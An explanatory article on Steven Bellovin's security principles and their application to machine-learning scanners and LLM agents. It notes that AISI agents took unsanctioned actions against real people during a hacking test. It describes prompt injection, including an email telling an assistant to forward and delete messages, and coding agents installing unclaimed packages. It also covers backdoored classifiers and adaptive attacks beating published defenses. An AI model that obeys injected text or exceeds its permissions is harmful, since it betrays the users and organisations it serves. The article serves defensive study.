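# Steven Bellovin's security-engineering principles and AI systems

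## What does Bellovin say makes systems secure or insecure?

Steven M. Bellovin is an American computer scientist who studies network security. He spent more than 20 years at Bell Labs and later AT&T Labs Research. In 1994 he and William Cheswick published *Firewalls and Internet Security*, the first book on firewalls, barriers that let permitted traffic pass between networks and block the rest. He joined the computer science faculty at Columbia University in 2005, and in 2012 he began a one-year term as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. He has since retired from Columbia and is now a senior affiliate scholar at Georgetown Law, according to the biography in *Don't Get Hacked!* (2026), his free guide for home users.

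In *Thinking Security: Stopping Next Year's Hackers*, published in November 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, Bellovin treats security as a property of whole systems, which no single product can supply. He wrote for people who ran corporate networks, years before companies began connecting language models to their email and databases, and his principles are easiest to follow in that setting. On the book's first page (O'Reilly's *Preface*), he says security spending has had poor results because companies protect the wrong things and hurt productivity in the process.

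Richard Austin (2016) reviewed Bellovin's book *Thinking Security* for the IEEE newsletter *Cipher*. He called it charming and recommended it to administrators, architects and IT managers who know the basics but have not yet asked why the usual measures should work. He did not dispute or test Bellovin's argument.

### Old answers on new checklists

In *Why I Wrote Thinking Security* (2015), Bellovin explained that he wrote the book because he was unhappy with common security advice, which had once been sound but no longer fit a changed world. He described how this happens in a set of slides, also titled *Thinking Security*, from his time at the Federal Trade Commission. Researchers find a good new defense, practitioners adopt it as best practice, and auditors add it to their checklists. Then the technology or the threat changes and the defense becomes nearly useless, but it stays on the checklists.

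His main example is the password. The familiar rules about strong passwords go back to a 1979 paper by Robert Morris and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. Computers then stored passwords in a scrambled form, and anyone with a login could read the scrambled list. An attacker could not unscramble an entry, but could scramble one guess after another and look for a match. Passwords had at most eight characters, and Bellovin recounts that the researchers' computers held a dictionary with only about 75,000 English words that short, so an attacker needed at most about that many guesses to find any password that was an ordinary word. Adding digits and punctuation made the search much longer without burdening users much, since even a heavy user might have had logins on only three computers.

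A person today may have hundreds of logins, and Bellovin considers reusing passwords across them a much greater problem than choosing simple ones. The strength of a password matters little until someone breaks into a site and steals its password database, so Bellovin calls a guessed password "the second failure." By then the thief can already reach the user's data on that site, and the guessed password does further harm mainly on other sites where the user has chosen the same one. Someone can also try guesses at the login page, but the site can notice and block them. A strong password doesn't help against phishing, where a fake message or site tricks the user into typing it in, or against malicious software that records keystrokes.

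He applies the same reasoning to the usual replacements for passwords. The RSA SecurID token, for instance, contains a cryptographic secret, and a server has a copy. In Columbia University's *Author interview* of February 2016, he asked why anyone should expect that server to be safer than the password file. The objection applies to any scheme in which the server stores a secret, but not to asymmetric cryptography, where the server can hold a public key that is useless to a thief. In *Thinking Security*, a July talk, Bellovin (2015) recommended this method for servers that attackers might break into. His 2026 book has good evidence for it: after Google gave all its employees hardware keys that log in by cryptography, compromises from password theft fell to zero.

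For sites that still use passwords, Bellovin now recommends at least 15 lower-case letters. If the letters are random, an attacker faces 26<sup>15</sup> combinations, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Seven characters drawn from the 95 on a US keyboard give 95<sup>7</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Bellovin mistakenly prints a far smaller number for 26<sup>15</sup> and concludes that the two are about equal. The longer password actually has about 24 million times as many combinations, so his error understates his case.

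Some of his own advice has aged too. Ten years ago he wrote approvingly of antivirus software, but he is now unsure whether everyone still needs it. Yet he also says that almost all of the 2026 book could have appeared unchanged a decade earlier. Both can be true if the method of reasoning outlasts the tools, which is what he set out to show in *Thinking Security*.

### What are you protecting, and against whom?

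Bellovin wants every design to start with two questions: what are you trying to protect, and against whom? The answers form a threat model, which states what the defender is protecting, who is likely to attack it, why, and with what abilities. In his slides *Threat Models*, Bellovin defines a threat as an adversary who is both motivated and able to exploit a vulnerability. His own house has glass windows that are easy to break, while banks, which face different threats, keep their money in vaults. O'Reilly's *Threat Models*, a book chapter on the subject, begins with the observation that the correct answer to most simple security questions is "it depends."

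Designers can know about a vulnerability and still misjudge the attackers. Early American mobile phones sent identifying numbers over the air, and an eavesdropper could copy them into another phone. According to Bellovin, the designers knew this but overestimated the cost of the attack and the skill it required. They also assumed that few people would own mobile phones, and that anyone who cloned one would do so to avoid paying for calls. But electronics repair technicians bought ordinary test equipment, phones became widespread, and criminals wanted clones to escape wiretaps.

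To help defenders avoid such errors, Bellovin sorts attackers into four types by how skilled they are and how much they care about hitting a particular target.

| Attacker | Skill | Focus | Typical behavior | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy hacker | Low | Low | Runs ready-made attack programs against anyone they work on | Ordinary care; a firewall at the edge of the network, with scanning of email and web traffic |
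| Opportunistic hacker | High | Low | Usually wants money, and will take it from any victim | Defenses good enough that the attacker moves on; protected links to other companies |
| Targetier | Low | High | Researches one victim in depth; is sometimes a disgruntled insider | Internal firewalls around particular resources |
| Advanced persistent threat | High | High | Uses flaws the software vendor does not know about, along with burglary, bribery and blackmail | Nothing gives high assurance; internal barriers can contain the damage |

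The best attackers in the last row are national intelligence agencies. "Targetier" is an old word to which Bellovin gave a new meaning.

The differences in the final column follow from his account of how a firewall works. A firewall must stand at a chokepoint in the network, the machines behind it must generally share one security policy, and everyone inside must be trustworthy. Joy hackers seldom break any of these conditions. A good opportunistic hacker looks for machines whose policies differ, where the second condition fails. Targetiers may come in through a link to another company, which breaks the first condition, or may already work in the building, which breaks the third. An intelligence agency will get inside somehow.

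Neither axis has a unit of measurement, and a defender can easily put an attacker in the wrong row. Bellovin tells of a family whose defenses assumed opportunistic attackers, but whose neighbor was a targetier. After they angered him by calling the police about his behavior, he spent weeks cracking their WiFi password and breaking into their computers, then tried to frame them for serious crimes.

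### Why complexity is "fatal"

Bellovin told Columbia University that "from a security perspective, complexity is fatal." When he and Cheswick wrote about firewalls in 1994, laptops were rare and companies had few Internet links to one another. By 2015, a large company had hundreds or thousands of connections that bypassed its firewall, and employees carried their own phones in and out of the network. Contractors, vendors and auditors needed access to internal databases. It had become hard to say where a company's internal network ended.

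Bellovin attributes insecurity partly to bugs. All software has them, larger programs have more, and some will let an attacker in. He recalls that critics of a proposed anti-ballistic missile system pointed out that its communications alone would need about a million lines of code. A web browser now has about 30 times as many.

Security also depends on how a system's parts affect one another, which is what Bellovin means by calling it a systems problem. Components that are sound on their own can fail in combination, and a protection can move a weakness without removing it. If a company encrypts a file, a thief's best target becomes wherever the company keeps the key, and the company loses access to the file if it loses the key.

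Security products add complexity of their own. A firewall has to interpret every protocol that passes through it, which takes a lot of intricate code, and Bellovin asks why anyone should think that code is correct. Antivirus software inspects files throughout the computer and runs with special privileges, so it enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can supply input to a system or interfere with it.

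Bellovin's evidence doesn't support calling complexity "fatal." He says that nobody can really tell whether a given subsystem is secure, and he treats complexity as a rule of thumb, alongside a product's track record. To compare two designs, he suggests a score called the relative attack surface quotient. The analyst counts vulnerable points such as open network connections and privileged programs, gives each a weight, and adds them up. The analyst can use the score to rank the designs, but not to tell whether either is safe. In his 2026 book, Bellovin also describes Google's Chrome browser as very secure despite its size, and considers phones inherently safer than laptops because engineers have learned more about writing secure software. Complexity makes security harder and more expensive to achieve, but skilled engineering can offset some of that.

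### The Target breach and internal barriers

The breach at Target, the American retail chain, shows how a blurred boundary can fail. Bellovin recounts in the Columbia University interview that the attackers obtained the network credentials of Target's heating and air conditioning contractor, which could access Target's network from outside. Because the network had little internal division, they could move freely through it to the payment system, where they stole customers' card numbers.

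The attackers came in through an account that Target had approved, so a stronger outer firewall would not have helped much. Bellovin recommends internal firewalls around the sensitive parts, above all the payment system. The stolen credentials would still have let the attackers in, but they would also have had to get past an internal firewall to reach the card data. Security engineers call this defense in depth, which means using several protections so that the failure of one is not enough to cause the loss.

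Bellovin gives a procedure for deciding where to put such barriers. The designer draws a diagram of the system, assumes for each machine and link that an attacker has taken it over, and estimates how likely that is and what would follow. Wherever both the likelihood and the consequences are serious, the designer finds a defense. In one of his examples, an outsider could reach a company's databases by hacking its web servers, but also through an easily overlooked link to the rest of the company.

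### Bugs, costs and sins

The procedure assumes that parts will fail because Bellovin expects them to. He told Columbia University that buggy code is the biggest cause of security problems, as it was 20 years earlier, and that he finds it hard to imagine a defense against it. Programmers now write better code, he said, but their programs are bigger and more complex. This was his expert judgment, and he offered no count of breaches by cause.

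In his 2015 talk, Bellovin uses a small example to show how an ordinary mistake becomes a security hole. A specification requires a program to accept lines of 1,024 characters. The programmer sets aside space for exactly that many, plus one for an end marker. The tester enters a line of 1,024 characters and it works, so the program meets the requirement. The specification doesn't cover longer lines, and nobody tests them. A hacker then wonders what happens with 2,000 characters. If the program never checks the length, the extra characters can spill into neighboring memory and overwrite whatever is there.

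Vendors issue patches for bugs like this one, but patches can have bugs too. Bellovin notes that Apple once released an iPhone update that stopped the phone from making calls. He advises home users to wait a few days before installing an update, but no longer, because criminals study each patch to learn what flaw it fixes.

No amount of money removes every bug, so a company has to decide how much protection is worth buying. Bellovin argues that a business exists to achieve its goals, and that staying secure is not one of them. He considers insecurity a cost, "not a state of sin," and security measures costs as well. A firm may reasonably leave out a protection that is too expensive for the threats it faces, provided it is very sure what it could lose and who might want it. In the interview, he gives the example of Amazon, which generally did not ask customers for the extra security code on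 their cards. It accepted some fraud because easy ordering earned it more than the fraud cost.

The calculation works for Amazon because the company both saves the money and bears the loss. It works less well for a website that skimps on protecting its password database, since much of the damage falls on users who reused their passwords elsewhere.

### From threat model to assurance

Bellovin and 13 co-authors later condensed this way of working into a sequence of steps. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes good security engineering in general before assessing client-side scanning, in which software searches the content on a user's device for targeted material and reports any matches. The engineer starts with a realistic threat model and derives from it a security policy, which states what actions the system must prevent or detect. Protection mechanisms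 such as access controls, cryptography and alarms then implement the policy. The last step is assurance, which means checking the system's design, implementation and operation to justify confidence in it. Bellovin and his co-authors add that the engineer must also ask who has an incentive to protect the system and who suffers when it fails, a question the Amazon example leaves open.

In a bank, for example, the threat might be a dishonest employee. The policy requires more than one officer to authorize any important transaction, and the mechanism is software that blocks the transaction until a second officer approves it. Assurance means checking that the software does this, and that it continues to do so once the bank is using it.

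Policies of this kind have failed badly, and Abelson and colleagues blame trusted insiders rather than faulty software. Edward Snowden could leak thousands of secret documents because he helped maintain the National Security Agency's technical security. Nick Leeson could destroy Barings Bank because he appeared to make most of its profits, and executives trusted him. Bellovin's remark about buggy code does not extend to these cases, because better programming would not have stopped either man.

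They also explain why the definition of a trusted computing base includes people. The term, which comes from the US Department of Defense, means the hardware, software and people whose failure or disloyalty can break the security policy. This set is large in a complex system, and the authors want engineers to make it as small as possible.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which support Bellovin's argument. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design as small and simple as possible, so that people can test and validate it. Abelson and colleagues treat this as equivalent to minimizing the trusted computing base, and it also addresses Bellovin's complaint about complexity. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access its job requires. Under that rule, the credentials stolen from Target's heating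 contractor would have given access only to the systems the contractor needed for its work.

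## What has Bellovin written about machine learning under attack?

*Bugs in our pockets*, which also set out the steps from threat model to assurance, is the fullest account of machine learning under attack that carries Bellovin's name. Abelson and colleagues released it in October 2021, two months after Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' photos for child sexual abuse material. In a revised version, published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2024, they ask readers to regard all 14 of them as joint first authors, so the analysis belongs to the group and not to Bellovin in particular.

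Client-side scanning grew out of a long dispute over encryption. When a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company has no readable copy on its servers to search or give to the police. Since 2018, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies have lobbied for scanning messages on the device, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters say this lets the police investigate serious crimes while keeping the encryption intact. The authors reply that encryption means little if software has already searched the message.

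### How a scanner decides on a match

One way to find targeted images is perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash function reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that stays the same or nearly the same after resizing or re-encoding. The scanner looks for each fingerprint on a list compiled by a child-protection organization, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Apple's NeuralHash requires an exact match, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA accepts fingerprints that are numerically close. Either way, the scanner can find only pictures already on the list, or slight variants of them.

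The alternative is a machine-learning classifier. Its developer trains it on examples of both innocent and targeted images, and it can then flag a picture that nobody has catalogued. Abelson and colleagues call classifiers the best current way to filter video and usually the best way to filter text. Video matters because most child sexual abuse material has been video for some years.

Both methods take in an unencrypted image and return a verdict, and both make mistakes. The authors conclude that the two have very similar security properties, but the evidence for each is different. For hashing, they cite attacks on NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, two systems that companies built for this purpose. For classifiers, they rely on general research into fooling image recognition and report no attack on a working abuse classifier.

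Companies have long run both kinds of scanner on their own servers, where they can keep the algorithm secret, use as much computing power as they like and compare material across millions of accounts. Spam filters, for example, learn from all the people who click "report spam." A scanner on a phone has less computing power and has access to only one person's data, and anyone who owns the phone can take the software apart.

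### Apple's design

Apple was the first company to propose a concrete system, and it tried to limit what the system could do. Apple would add a fingerprint to its list only if child-safety organizations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Each phone would receive the list with its normal software updates and check photos only if the owner had turned on iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage.

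The phone would not be able to determine whether a photo matched. Apple's servers could identify matches only after a device had produced 30 of them, and would then receive low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. The servers would run another, secret hash function to filter out errors, and an Apple employee would look at the remaining pictures before the company reported anyone.

This system used perceptual hashing. At the same time, Apple announced a separate machine-learning detector that would warn users under 18 who seemed about to send or receive a nude picture. It would also notify the parents of those under 13.

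### Getting a forbidden image past the scanner

The simplest attack on a detector is evasion, in which someone alters a targeted image until the scanner passes it. An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a machine-learning component give the wrong answer. Two teams, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, showed in 2013 that tiny changes could do this. An attacker who has the model can calculate how each pixel affects its output, then change many pixels slightly to push the output toward the wrong answer. A person looking at the altered image may not notice the changes.

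Perceptual hashes have the same weakness. Abelson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Creţu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested such attacks on client-side scanning. For 99.9% of the images, they found nearly imperceptible changes that stopped the scanner from recognizing the image. A company could accept looser matches to catch the altered images, but it would then flag orders of magnitude more images, too many for people to review.

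An attacker can practice against a scanner that runs on a phone. Programmers took about two weeks to reverse-engineer a version of NeuralHash that Apple had already included in iOS 14. Apple's cryptography would have hidden the match result from the phone, but this would not have helped much against evasion. Someone who already has a forbidden picture can compute its fingerprint before and after altering it, and only needs to see that the fingerprint has changed.

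Keeping the scanner on a server makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Qingying Hao and colleagues fooled perceptual hashing systems using only a limited number of queries. They also found that an alteration that works against one hash function often works against others, which makes using several at once a weaker defense.

When the paper came out, researchers had already broken most defenses for classifiers, and others made the classifier perform noticeably worse. All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, so it shows how weak detectors were then, but not how well a newer one would work.

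### Making an innocent image look guilty

An attacker can also make a harmless picture trigger a report. Two different images with the same perceptual hash form a collision, and some collisions happen by chance. The paper shows two accidental pairs from ImageNet, a research database of 14 million pictures. An attacker, however, needs an innocent-looking picture whose hash matches that of a particular image on the list. Cryptographers call this a second preimage, and for many perceptual hash functions it is easy to make. Within 48 hours of the publication of the NeuralHash code, anonymous programmers had made several and released a toolkit for producing more.

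Someone could use such pictures to get an enemy reported. People already harass journalists by sending them real abuse images and tipping off the authorities, and automatic reporting could make this easier to do on a large scale. Protesters or distributors of abuse material could also overwhelm the system's operators with false alarms. Similar attacks work on classifiers, and having the classifier on a phone helps the attacker because he can keep testing versions of a picture until one sets off the alarm.

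Apple's safeguards would have made this much harder than the toolkit suggests. An attacker would have had to get at least 30 doctored pictures into the victim's photo library, and the pictures would also have had to match under a secret hash function that the attacker could not test. A human reviewer would then have seen that the pictures were harmless. Abelson and colleagues answer that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold, as they could to search for other material. This is a reason to distrust the safeguards over time, but it does not show that they would have failed as designed.

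### Corrupting the detector before it reaches the phone

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, before the model scans any pictures. Spammers try this by sending spam to their own email accounts and clicking "not spam." Someone who could alter the examples sent to a child-protection organization might similarly teach a classifier to ignore some type of abuse material.

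A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose. The paper describes a classifier that secretly recognizes one person in any photo and reports the photo as abuse material.

Hash lists allow a related attack. An attacker alters an illegal image so that its fingerprint matches that of, say, a well-known photo of the Tiananmen protests. The organizations that maintain the list add the image because it is illegal, and the scanner then matches the protest photo too. Apple's rule about two jurisdictions would not necessarily stop this, since both organizations would have good reason to approve the image. The human reviewer would be the remaining protection.

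Poisoning and backdoors work against servers too, because the tampering happens during training or while someone compiles the list. But an attacker gains more on the device. A scanner on a server has access only to what people upload, while a small change to the settings of one on a phone can let it search private photos and notes that the owner never meant to share. Regular updates to the scanner also give an attacker more chances to tamper with it.

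### Copying the model and recovering its training data

In an attack called model extraction, an outsider tries to copy a classifier running on a server by sending it many inputs and training a second model on the answers. The company can watch for suspicious sequences of queries and cut the person off, which Bellovin and his co-authors describe as the only real defense known at the time. That defense no longer works once the model is on the attacker's phone, where he can query it without limit or try to pull it directly out of the software.

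A copied model makes the evasion attacks easier and may also reveal its training data. Researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive training examples from machine-learning models. Here, those examples would be pictures of abused children, so a leak would harm the victims again and could amount to illegal distribution. Abelson and colleagues conclude that large parts of any such model would have to stay on a server, which undercuts the idea of scanning on the device.

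Fingerprints can also reveal the pictures they were made from. In 2021 Neal Krawetz showed that a PhotoDNA hash can be turned back into a grayscale thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels. That can be enough to identify a person whose face fills most of the picture, or to show how many people are present and where they are. PhotoDNA hashes are therefore not anonymous, and putting a list of them on every phone would be risky. NeuralHash produces shorter fingerprints, and Bellovin and his coauthors consider it much less vulnerable to this attack.

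The risk of leaks also makes the system hard to check. If publishing a model could expose illegal images, the model has to stay secret, and outsiders can't easily find out what it searches for. A government could then add political material to the targets without the public noticing.

### False alarms at a billion images a day

A scanner that makes very few mistakes can still accuse many people when it checks enough images. Suppose, as an illustration, that it checks one billion innocent images a day and wrongly flags one in every million:

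1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 wrongful flags a day

That comes to 365,000 false flags a year. Suppose also that people send 100 targeted images a day and the scanner catches every one. About 91% of the 1,100 daily flags would still be wrong, because innocent images are so much more common. The authors use a higher error rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a service carrying billions of messages a day would have to review millions of them.

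Apple's threshold of 30 matches works well if errors are independent. At one error per million, someone with 10,000 photos should expect 0.01 false matches and would have practically no chance of reaching 30. But errors often come in groups. A person may take 40 nearly identical pictures, and if one matches by accident, the rest may too.

A classifier's errors can also fall more heavily on some groups than others. Abelson and colleagues imagine a text scanner trained on Albanian slang for drugs and guns but on little ordinary Albanian, which might wrongly flag many Albanian speakers. Europol, the European Union's police agency, already searches for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that searching everyone's phone for such words would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

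### More software and more people to trust

These attacks led the authors back to familiar principles. Phones are safer than laptops partly because each app generally can't read another app's data. A scanner built into the operating system could read everything, so it would enlarge the attack surface, and a bug in it could expose the whole phone. A similar failure had already occurred with Green Dam, a program that China ordered for all new PCs in 2009. The government promoted it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong," the name of a banned spiritual movement. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

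The trusted computing base would also grow to include the organizations that choose the targets, everyone who supplies them with examples, and the people who write and deliver the updates. Intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to bribe, coerce or hack any of them. French and Dutch police showed what control of updates can do when they took over the update server of EncroChat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, and sent its users a version that was easy to intercept.

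Apple's two-jurisdiction rule follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which no party can authorize a critical action alone. The authors ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus jointly submitted a list. They also note that Apple had given way to governments before, for example by moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to centers run by a state-owned company.

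Most of these objections would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake, because it would still search for whatever its operators told it to. Better machine learning could address the objections about evasion and false alarms, but not the one about who controls the list.

Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing its design and for delaying the launch after the attacks on NeuralHash. By the 2024 version of the paper, Apple appeared to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts of the plan, so nobody tested its safeguards on a billion phones.

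### What Bellovin has said in his own name

Bellovin has said much less about machine learning on his own, and he explained why in *Parting Thoughts*, the slides for his farewell talk at Columbia on April 30, 2024. Over the previous ten years, he wrote, "when I should have been learning ML, I was learning law," which he gave as one reason he did so little modern security work.

The list of publications that Bellovin keeps on his website runs to mid-2026, and its few titles about machine learning or AI mostly concern law, privacy and fairness. They include a 2014 article on location tracking, a 2019 essay on biased algorithms and two co-written 2024 reports on how people can challenge decisions that governments make with automated systems. He published ten posts on his personal blog, *SMBlog*, between March 2023 and May 2026, none of them about AI.

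One of those posts, from October 2025, does touch on automated scanning. In it he criticized a Michigan bill that would have made websites filter out pornography, and remarked that automated moderation tools "don't work" and human ones "don't scale." He gave no evidence for this, and his view is harsher than the 2021 paper's, which found automated tools useful on servers when thousands of human moderators back them up.

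Bellovin's most direct remarks on AI security are in his farewell slides. He wrote that nobody really knows why complex machine-learning systems produce the output they do. He also asked whether attackers could drive such a system "into weird states" and whether valuable models would give thieves a new target. The 2021 paper covers the same concerns in more detail.

He also worried about code written by AI. Models learn from existing programs, and he noted that there are many examples of bad code but few of code known to be secure. When he tried ChatGPT informally, it gave him two buggy programs and an insecure one. He joked that the mother of "Little Bobby Tables" must have trained it, referring to a comic strip in which she gives her son a name that contains a database command and his school loses its student records when it enters the name. An informal test from 2024 is weak evidence about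 the models of late 2026, but it is the only experiment with a language model in the slides.

Bellovin treated machine learning as a possible defense as well as a danger. He listed it with ease of use as one of two defenses that might stop many kinds of attack at once, "if we can make them work." When a reporter asked how copyright law affects independent security testing of AI models, he declined to give an opinion, saying the answer had seemed obvious to him until he watched real lawyers argue about it.

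## Do threat models and layered defenses work for language models and AI agents?

A scanner like Apple's can only flag a picture or let it pass. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools and take a series of actions by itself, can do much more damage when someone fools it. Bellovin's two questions, what you are protecting and against whom, are still a good place to start. The threat model below applies his method to an agent and is not his own analysis.

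### An agent that handles email

Suppose a company gives an employee an agent that reads her email, sends messages for her and installs software on her computer. The company wants to protect her email, the trust that colleagues and customers place in her messages, her computer, and anything the computer can reach on the company's network.

All four of Bellovin's types of attacker could target the agent. A joy hacker can copy a trick from a website and mail it to thousands of people, and a more skilled thief can write a new one. A disgruntled former colleague knows which names and projects would make a message convincing. An intelligence agency could tamper with a software package that the agent is likely to install. None of them needs a password to begin, because anyone with the employee's email address can send text that the agent will read. The attachments, web pages and software documentation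 that it opens are also untrusted inputs.

| What the agent may do | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Find contracts, personal details and password-reset links |
| Send messages | Pass those on to himself, or write to colleagues in the employee's name |
| Install software | Run his own program on the computer and explore the network from there |

These privileges are more dangerous together. An attacker who could only make the agent read mail would learn nothing, but one who can also make it send messages can have the contents sent to him. In Bellovin's procedure for placing barriers, the designer takes each part of the system in turn and assumes an attacker controls it. An attacker who controls the language model gets everything in the table, unless something other than the model limits what the agent can do.

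### Commands and data on one channel

The most direct way to take over the model is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, gives an example in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). An AI assistant receives an email telling it to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outside address, then delete them and the email itself, and it complies.

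Schneier compares this to a weakness in the telephone system of the 1960s. AT&T's switches received commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a hacker named John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it had to redesign the switch to stop this kind of attack altogether. Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, sent commands over a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switch by playing tones into the phone.

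Many software flaws arise because a computer can run an attacker's data as commands, as with the overlong line in Bellovin's example. A programmer can fix that flaw by checking the line's length, but a language model has no comparable place for a check. It receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes, and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens have authority. Its designers also cannot simply stop the data from affecting its behavior, because a useful assistant should change the calendar when an email says that a meeting has moved to Thursday.

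In a 2025 essay reprinted in Schneier's newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan reviewed the obvious defenses against prompt injection. Attackers can include the special markers that developers put around trusted text, and they can claim the higher rank that developers give to some instructions. A second model that checks the first is another model for attackers to fool. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), they call the problem "unsolvable," but they also write that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The second statement is easier to defend, since the failure of known defenses does not rule out a better one.

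### Coding agents and unclaimed names

An agent can also go wrong by following instructions that someone wrote in good faith. In a test reported in August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defense contractors, large technology companies and other members of the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 files published for language models to read. Of these, 120, each on a different site, referred to an unregistered software package or domain name. Schneier quotes the results in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons, including abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that an AI system made up.

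The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that made any computer running them contact the researchers' server. A computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The responses show that the attack works inside real companies, but they don't give a failure rate, because the researchers couldn't count the agents that read the files and installed nothing.

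A filter for malicious text would not have flagged these files. The danger came from the unclaimed name, which anyone could register after the company published its instructions. A rule allowing the email agent to install only packages on an approved list would have helped more in its case.

### Where is the weak point?

Schneier has changed his emphasis. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, published in May 2020 and reposted on his blog in 2023, he expected most attackers to come in through ordinary insecure software. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun. Schneier pointed out that a hacker could more easily break into the computer and swap the labels for "gun" and "turtle." He drew on the history of cryptography, where attackers seldom break a good cipher because the software around it is much weaker. Bellovin holds a similar view about buggy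 code.

By 2025, Schneier and Raghavan were arguing that the weakness lies in how agents process input. They describe an agent as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. While a pilot's enemy tries to act faster than the pilot, an agent's attacker can write what the agent observes, because the agent has to read untrusted web pages and messages to be useful. The agent may therefore do what the attacker wants even if its software has no bugs.

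The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In 2020, Schneier was writing mainly about systems that took in data and returned a label, so an attacker who wanted a company's files had to find another way in. If the company uses an email agent, the attacker can send it a message instead. The coding-agent test falls between these cases, because an unclaimed package name is an old kind of software problem, but the agent unwisely trusted it. Neither essay counts real breaches by cause, so Schneier's forecast that most attacks would avoid the machine-learning part remains untested.

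Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, also warns that an AI system can cause harm without an attacker. It can do so while pursuing the goal someone gave it, because people never spell out everything they don't want. For example, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backward because it had no sensors on its back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more serious behavior when it set agents a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so these counts are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

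Bellovin's second question fits such cases badly, because it is about an adversary with a motive, and these agents were trying to finish an assigned task. The idea of a trusted computing base fits better, because it covers failure as well as disloyalty. A company that lets an agent send mail and install software has made the agent part of its trusted computing base.

### What three layers are worth

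If one protection can fail, Bellovin's answer is to add others behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind this advice. When layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their separate miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let through

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 would succeed. But if the attacks that defeat one layer also defeat the other two, the extra layers add nothing, and 1,000 would succeed. The true success rate could be anywhere up to 10%.

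Whether protections fail independently matters even more when there are many layers. Ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes this calculation and warns about shared failures.

Layers can fail together even when separate teams build them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a proof by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to cause this. If a fifth of attacks are hard, and each layer misses half of those but catches all the rest, then each layer misses 10% overall, as before. Three such layers let through 0.2 × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 2.5% of attacks, even though they have no flaw in common. That is 25 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

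All these figures also hold only if attackers don't learn from what works. An attacker who finds one message that gets past every layer can send it to other people with the same defenses and succeed close to 100% of the time, whatever the average success rate was.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden answers out of a model). The papers that introduced most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests generally used fixed lists of old attacks or attack methods not designed for the specific defense.

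Nasr and colleagues instead let their attacks improve. In one version, a program tried a batch of injections and scored how close each came to working. A language model then rewrote the highest-scoring ones for the next round. The table gives results for several prompt-injection defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
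| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate model to screen the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also screens the input with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

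Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defenses and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defense they faced. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses.

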